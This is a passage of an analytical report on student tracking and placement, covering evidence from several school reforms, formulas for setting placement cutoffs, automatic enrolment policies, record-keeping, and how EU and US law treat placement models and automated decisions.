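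A head teacher choosing under present conditions needs to know the typical result, though Marks is right that the study can't show how well mixed classes would work with better teaching. In her medical comparison, she also mentions only the overall effect and leaves out the clearer loss for the strongest pupils. Based on the study, schools with sets have no good reason to expect that mixing will help their weaker pupils, and mixed schools have a reason to look at what their strongest pupils are doing. The study can't show what would happen if a school switched, because none of the schools in it did.

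### Comparing the results

These cases differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes, such as access to a course, learning, and completion of the next course. A student can improve on one of these without improving on another.

| Case | Access to courses | Learning | Later courses or college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Everyone took algebra or higher in ninth grade | No gain in test scores | No rise in college entry |
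| California, eighth grade | Algebra enrolment rose from 16% to 65% | Modest average loss by tenth grade | Better-off schools added geometry |
| Rockville Centre | Everyone took algebra by eighth grade | No loss for the strongest | More students in every group completed advanced maths |
| San Francisco | Nobody took algebra at school before ninth grade | Not covered by the enrolment records | AP maths fell at first, then partly recovered |
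| Sequoia | The weakest students started algebra a year earlier | Gain of 0.19 for the weakest | More passed second-year algebra |
| England | Pupils in mixed schools shared the same classes | Loss of 0.14 for the strongest | Not measured |

A narrower gap is not always an improvement. In England, the gap between the highest and lowest thirds was 0.18 standard deviations smaller in mixed schools, and about three-quarters of that difference came from slower progress in the highest third. In Sequoia, the gap between students at grade level and those below it shrank from about 1.27 to 1.15 standard deviations because the weaker group did better. San Francisco kept all its students in the same courses for longer, but its large racial gaps remained.

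Extra support for students and teachers seems to matter. Rockville Centre ran workshops, Sequoia trained its teachers and gave them time to plan, and Chicago's weaker students did better with a double period of maths. In the English mixed schools, the typical teacher had about two days of maths training a year from colleagues and half a day from outsiders, compared with about 15 days in Sequoia. The courses open to the strongest students matter too. Sequoia left its top third in harder courses, while San Francisco closed the usual route to calculus.

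The research can't establish that these conditions caused the successes. The cases are few, and they differ in age group, course, decade and country. Even the Sequoia trial tested several changes at once.

| | Ordinary teaching | Trained teachers with extra planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate courses | Comparison group | Nobody |
| Mixed algebra class | Nobody | Reform group |

Two of the four combinations are missing, so more than one explanation fits the gain of 0.19. The move to algebra might have produced all of it, with the training adding nothing. Or algebra alone might have set the weakest students back by 0.10, and the training might have added 0.29. Chicago's experience makes the second explanation more plausible, but Chicago's students and schools were different.

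The results for students at grade level give some evidence about the effect of the teacher training. These students would have taken algebra anyway, so the reform changed only their teachers' training and, slightly, the mix of their classmates. Their scores rose by a statistically insignificant 0.07, which suggests that the training was not enough to raise everyone's results by much. It may have mainly helped students who would otherwise have fallen behind.

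How much students benefit from a reform may depend as much on the lower track it replaces as on the support they receive. In Sequoia, pre-algebra taught less advanced material, did not count towards the state universities' maths requirement, and almost never led to geometry the next year, so students had a lot to gain by leaving it. A low set in an English school covers much of the same maths as the set above, so weaker pupils have less to gain when schools end that kind of separation.

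## Placement rules that leave room for mistakes

Schools that keep separate courses will put some students in the wrong one, whether they rely on a test, a teacher or a model. The mistake may last a term or the rest of the student's schooling, depending on where the school sets its cutoff, whether later evidence can change the placement, and what help a student gets after moving up.

### Setting the cutoff

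Suppose that passing the higher course is worth *B* to a student, failing it costs *C*, and a student in the lower track gets neither. If the chance of passing is *p*, moving up is worth *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. This is above zero when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of passing (*B*) is 3 and the harm of failing (*C*) is 1, the cutoff is 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%. Three out of four students at that cutoff will fail, but the benefit to the one who passes equals the total harm to the other three.

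Litschwartz and colleagues report that the New York colleges generally chose cutoffs to keep either enrolment or pass rates about the same as before instead. The table compares the two approaches at an invented college with 100 students at each forecast, using the same values of *B* and *C*.

| Forecast chance of passing | Net value of moving this group up | Pass rate if the college admits this group and all stronger ones |
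|---|---|---|
| 80% | +220 | 80% |
| 65% | +160 | 72.5% |
| 50% | +100 | 65% |
| 35% | +40 | 57.5% |
| 20% | −20 | 50% |

If the pass rate has been 65% and the college wants to keep it there, it will turn away students with a 35% chance of passing. Admitting 100 of them would produce 35 passes and 65 failures, for a net gain of 40.

A fixed pass rate also makes a student's placement depend on who else applies. If the strongest 100 students went elsewhere, the college would have to turn away students with a 50% chance of passing as well. Colleges with many poorly prepared students would therefore turn away students whom a college with a stronger intake would admit.

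The simple formula assumes that nobody in the lower track ever passes the higher course. If a student has a chance *q* of passing it later, and the lower course costs *D* in time and fees, the cutoff becomes:

(*C* + *q* × *B* − *D*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Take Cara, whose chance of passing college-level maths is 40% if she starts now and 25% if she takes a remedial course first. If the remedial course costs her nothing, the cutoff is about 44% and she should take it. If it costs 0.3, the cutoff falls to about 36% and she should go straight into college-level maths. (This ignores the cost of failing the college-level course later.)

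The formula counts the student's gains and losses, but the college sets the cutoff. When a student fails, the student loses time and money, the teacher has a harder class, classmates may get slower lessons, and the college's pass rate drops. If the college instead holds back a student who would have passed, the student bears nearly all the loss, and nobody else sees it.

Colleges also have little financial reason to move students up. Litschwartz and colleagues estimate that using several measures for placement cost colleges about $60 per student. Colleges saved nothing overall by teaching fewer remedial courses, because they lost the tuition from those courses, but students and society as a whole did save money. A college that considered only its own costs would therefore tend to set the cutoff too high. The weight that Ichino and colleagues gave to wrongly moving up a Dutch pupil is *C*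 ÷ *B* in this formula. They think it should be well below 1, which implies a cutoff well below 50%.

### Scores that can only move a student up

Some systems let a new score raise a student's placement but never lower it. After the New York trial found that moving students down harmed them, the researchers barred downward moves in Minnesota and Wisconsin. According to Litschwartz and colleagues, most colleges that combine several measures now bar them too.

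The Netherlands applies this rule nationally. In *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025*, Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck (2026) explain that until 2022–23, a primary school had to reconsider its first advice if a pupil's test result was higher, but did not have to change it. Since 2023–24, the school has had to raise the advice in such cases unless it can explain why a change would not be in the pupil's interest. A test result below the first advice does not change it.

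Before the new rule, schools raised the advice for fewer than 30% of the pupils who qualified. The share rose to 76% in the rule's first year and was 71% in 2024–25. That year, schools raised the advice of 20% of all pupils, about twice the earlier share. About 29 schools still did not raise any pupil's advice, though each had at least five who qualified, according to a letter from the education ministry to parliament (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026).

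The rule helps disadvantaged pupils most often. In the low socio-economic group, 38% scored above their first advice, compared with 14% in the high group. This is mainly because disadvantaged pupils are more likely to start with advice for the lower vocational tracks, where many pupils of every background score above their advice. But schools raised the advice of 80% of qualifying pupils in the high group, a higher share than average. Overall, about 28% of the low group and 11% of the high group moved up. Even after these changes, 25% of the low group had advice for HAVO or higher, compared with 80% of the high group.

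The drawback is that more students move up by luck. With a reliability of 0.89 and a cutoff at the median, a single test keeps down about 24% of students whose true level is at the 60th percentile and moves up the same share of those at the 40th. The table shows the results for 100 students of each kind if a school adds a second, equally reliable test. The last column gives a weighted error total, with 3 points for each student wrongly kept down and 1 for each wrongly moved up.

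| Rule | 60th-percentile students kept down | 40th-percentile students moved up | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 24 | 24 | 96 |
| Move up after passing either of two tests | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| Use the average of two tests | 15 | 15 | 60 |

Letting students pass either test replaces more serious mistakes with less serious ones, but the total is 48 in both of the first two rows. Averaging the tests does just as well on these values and moves up far fewer students who aren't ready. An average with a lower cutoff would do better still. But a school that uses an average has to tell some families that their child qualified on the first test and lost the place because of the second.

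### Automatic enrolment with a right to decline

Many American students have had to ask for an advanced course or rely on a teacher to suggest it. Under automatic enrolment, a student who meets a set standard gets a place unless the family declines. Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller (2026), in *Closing the Gaps*, list Washington, North Carolina, Colorado, Illinois, Nevada and Texas among the states that have adopted such policies.

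A 2019 North Carolina law covers students from sixth grade upwards who reach the highest level on the state maths test. Schools must enrol them in the next advanced course unless a parent objects in writing. For 2025–26, 70,763 students qualified and schools placed 92% of them, according to the NC Department of Public Instruction's *Advanced Courses in Mathematics* (2025).

Texas places students by rank instead of by a fixed level. Under the Texas Education Code (2023), schools must enrol sixth graders in an advanced maths course that leads to algebra in eighth grade if they finished in the top 40% on the state's fifth-grade maths test, or on a local measure that includes class rank or fifth-grade coursework. Parents may opt their children out. In spring 2026, 32% of seventh graders took the eighth-grade maths test, up from 16% in 2023, according to the Texas Education Agency's *TEA Releases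 Spring 2026 STAAR® Results for Grades 3–8* (2026). The agency credits the law for the increase, but its figures include no comparison with students the law did not affect.

Dallas provides stronger evidence. It began automatic enrolment in 2019–20, before the state law. Vargas Castaño and colleagues compared it with a weighted combination of four other Texas districts whose earlier algebra enrolment had closely tracked Dallas's. The policy raised the share of students taking algebra before high school by 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the state's 47 largest districts, none showed a bigger rise.

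| Share taking algebra before high school | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Hispanic students | 23.4% | 37.2% |
| Black students | 15.4% | 20.1% |

The gap between Hispanic and White students narrowed considerably, but the gap between Black and White students did not. Only 35% of Black students met the fifth-grade standard, compared with 54% of Hispanic students and 70% of White students. Black students were also more likely to leave the district before eighth grade. The algebra pass rate fell to about 90% in one of the affected year groups, after nearly everyone had passed in earlier ones.

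Schools in Washington State automatically enrol students in advanced courses if they meet the state standard. *Leveling Up*, a study by the American research institute AIR, examines more than 70 districts that adopted the policy between 2013–14 and 2015–16. More students took advanced courses, with the largest gains among Black, Hispanic and low-income students, and neither grades nor graduation rates fell. But AIR found no significant effect on whether students entered college or stayed for a second year. AIR suggests that automatic enrolment in the last two years of high school may come too late to change students' plans.

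Telling students that they are ready for advanced courses may not be enough to get them to enrol. AIR's *Examining Effects of Advanced Course Automatic Enrollment Policies and Automatic Notification Tools* describes a randomised trial in 110 schools. A tool identified ninth graders who were ready for advanced courses and notified them, their families and their counsellors. Overall, the students were no more likely to take an advanced course the next year, although English learners were. Students were 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to plan to take an advanced course in eleventh grade, but they may not follow through.

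Automatic enrolment still needs a cutoff, and cutoffs vary widely. Wake County's let in about 80% of students, Texas enrols the top 40%, and North Carolina's law covers only students at the highest level. The policy does nothing for students just below the cutoff, so a high cutoff may mean that it mostly helps students who were already close to getting in.

Schools also have to carry out the policy. In North Carolina, two districts placed fewer than 15% of their eligible students, and small districts said they lacked maths teachers. In Washington, many eligible students still did not enrol, according to *Understanding Student Enrollment in Advanced Courses*.

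### Retesting and transfer

Students change after they are placed, so schools need to review placements regularly. Wake County recalculated every student's forecast each year as new test results came in. In the first two cohorts, a student who reached the 70% cutoff after either fifth or sixth grade qualified for the faster seventh-grade course.

The share of students who move each year ranges from about 2% in West Germany to about a third among the borderline students still in Wake County's faster sequence. Vargas Castaño and colleagues estimate that in Dallas, 20% of White students who began sixth grade in ordinary maths still reached algebra before high school, compared with 18% of Hispanic students and 9% of Black students.

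After three years, 71% to 72% of pupils in the Netherlands were at the level their primary school had advised. Pupils from the low socio-economic group were the most likely to have moved up or down.

| Position after three years | Low socio-economic group | Middle group | High group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the final advice | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Below it, or had repeated a year | 21% | 16% | 9% |

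These pupils left primary school before the duty to raise advice began, so the figures don't show its effects. They suggest that transfer corrected some advice that was too low for disadvantaged pupils. But more of these pupils fell behind than moved ahead, so more movement would not necessarily narrow the gap between rich and poor.

Moving down is often easier than moving up because of how schools divide the syllabus. Dougherty and colleagues describe Wake County's later arrangement, in which the faster sixth-grade course covered all of ordinary sixth-grade maths and about half of seventh-grade maths. The faster seventh-grade course covered the rest of seventh-grade maths and all of eighth-grade maths. A student who moved down after sixth grade would already know about half of the next course, while one who moved up would have missed about half a year of work, which a summer class could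 cover.

Frequent retesting makes luck a bigger problem. If a student at the 40th percentile could move up by passing any one of four tests like those in the earlier example, the chance of doing so would be about 67%. Averaging recent results would prevent this but would also delay a student who had caught up quickly. A school could give the latest test more weight, or ask students whose scores rise sharply to take one more test.

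### Later decisions and support

Postponing the choice of track gives a school more evidence, and many Dutch primary schools do this by advising two neighbouring tracks. But background still matters when the choice is made. Among pupils with such double advice, 51% of the high socio-economic group were at the higher of the two advised levels or beyond after three years, compared with 41% of the low group. In the low group, 47% were at the lower level or below. Two more years of shared lessons may reveal a child's ability, but they also give families more time to help.

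Support can do more than a change in the cutoff because it improves a student's chance of passing. Its value is the rise in that chance multiplied by (*B* + *C*), since each extra pass gains *B* and avoids *C*. With the earlier values, a student with a 20% chance would lose 0.2 on average by moving up. If tutoring raised the chance to 30%, the student would gain 0.2 on average. The tutoring is therefore worth 0.4 to a student who is moving up anyway, and a school should consider it if it costs less than that.

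Wake County offered tutoring to students just above its cutoff, yet low-income students still left the faster sequence sooner. Schools may need to direct such help carefully. Tutoring during the school day, for example, would reach students who have to look after younger siblings or catch a bus in the afternoon.

### Records that can reveal a self-fulfilling placement

In North Carolina, schools did not place 14% of eligible Black students in an advanced course, compared with 8% of eligible White students. The state has no way to record which parents declined placement in writing, so the difference could come from parents' choices, from schools that ignored the law, or from schools with no advanced course to offer, and each would need a different remedy.

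A school that wants to know whether its placements cause the results they predict needs more than scores and grades.

| What to record | What the school can check |
|---|---|
| The score, its inputs, the version of the model and the cutoff on the day | Whether students with the same forecast did better under a different cutoff |
| The place offered, the family's answer and the course taken | Whether the school withheld the place or the family declined it |
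| Who overruled the score, in which direction and why | Whether exceptions favour some groups |
| The date and result of every retest and transfer | Whether students who are ready to move up actually do |
| Results on a common test taken by both tracks | Whether similar students grow apart after placement |
| What happened to students who left | Whether dropouts hide harm in the lower track |

The common test is especially important because grades from two different courses can't be compared directly. Suppose students just above the cutoff scored 2 marks higher than students just below it when the school placed them, and 10 marks higher a year later. If two groups in the same track also started 2 marks apart and were still 2 marks apart a year later, the placement probably caused most of the extra 8 marks.

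The school should also record the student's track with every result it uses to retrain its model, so that the effect of easier lessons isn't mistaken for a lack of ability.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists four educational uses of AI as high-risk:

1. deciding who gets access or admission to educational institutions, or assigning people to them
2. evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
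3. assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
4. monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

A placement model assesses the level of education a student can access, so the Act would normally treat it as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not those that profile individuals, as a forecast based on a student's records generally does. A chart of rules written by people, like the Sequoia district's, would generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI, even if it kept down the same students.

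The provider, usually the company that supplies the model, must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also check that the system complies with the Act before selling it. A college that builds its own model takes on these duties. If a high-risk system keeps learning while in use, its provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. It is less clear how this rule applies to a model that a college retrains by hand every few years.

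Schools that use a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how it works, give trained staff the authority to oversee it, and tell students that it is in use. Public schools must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Students can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a resulting decision that significantly affects them. Schools must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But a self-fulfilling placement may take years to detect, so a school that kept the logs only for the minimum period would lose much of the evidence.

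These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for educational uses.

Data-protection law already applies to student placement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Under the regulation's preamble, solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern children.

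A school can't avoid Article 22 just by having a teacher sign every result. The person reviewing a decision needs the authority and information to change it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when another organisation relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company's placement score could be covered if schools nearly always follow it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of the rule to allow more automated decisions, as long as people can challenge them.

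### Disparate impact in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's list. The main protection against racial discrimination in schools and colleges that receive federal money is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. For decades, Title VI regulations also covered disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one racial group more than others without adequate justification. A placement model could have this effect even if race was not an input and nobody intended harm.

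Federal enforcement has weakened greatly. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to government agencies. An executive order of April 2025 told those agencies to give such cases low priority and to begin repealing the regulations. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

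Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but it is hard to prove when a placement model leaves out race. In federal court, a family would generally need evidence that officials chose or kept the model because of its effect on a racial group, and a gap in placement rates alone would rarely be enough. Some state laws offer more protection.

### Human review and appeals

European law relies heavily on human review, which can bring back the bias that a score was meant to remove. If Wake County's teachers and counsellors could freely overrule the score, some students who gained places through the model might lose them. The Dutch duty to raise advice has a similar weakness, because schools decide when an exception is in the pupil's interest.

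Appeals have a different problem, because families have to start them. At the colleges Litschwartz and colleagues studied, a student in a remedial course could move to the college-level course early only through a special appeals process. Suppose 100 richer and 100 poorer students are placed too low, 40 of the richer students and 10 of the poorer ones appeal, and half of the appeals from each group succeed. Then 20 richer students move up but only 5 poorer ones do, even though the appeals panel treats both groups alike.

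A school could instead review every student within a few points of the cutoff, whether or not the family asks. If half of these reviews also succeeded, 50 students from each group would move up. The reviewers could look at the student's work without seeing the family's address or income, and the school could let them raise a placement but not lower it.

This would take more staff time than waiting for appeals, and some of the students who moved up would struggle. It also wouldn't guarantee fair judgements, since a reviewer may guess a student's background from an essay or a school's name. But the school could compare how often reviewers moved up students with the same score from different groups, and then follow how those students did. With an appeals process alone, it would learn little about the students whose families never appealed.
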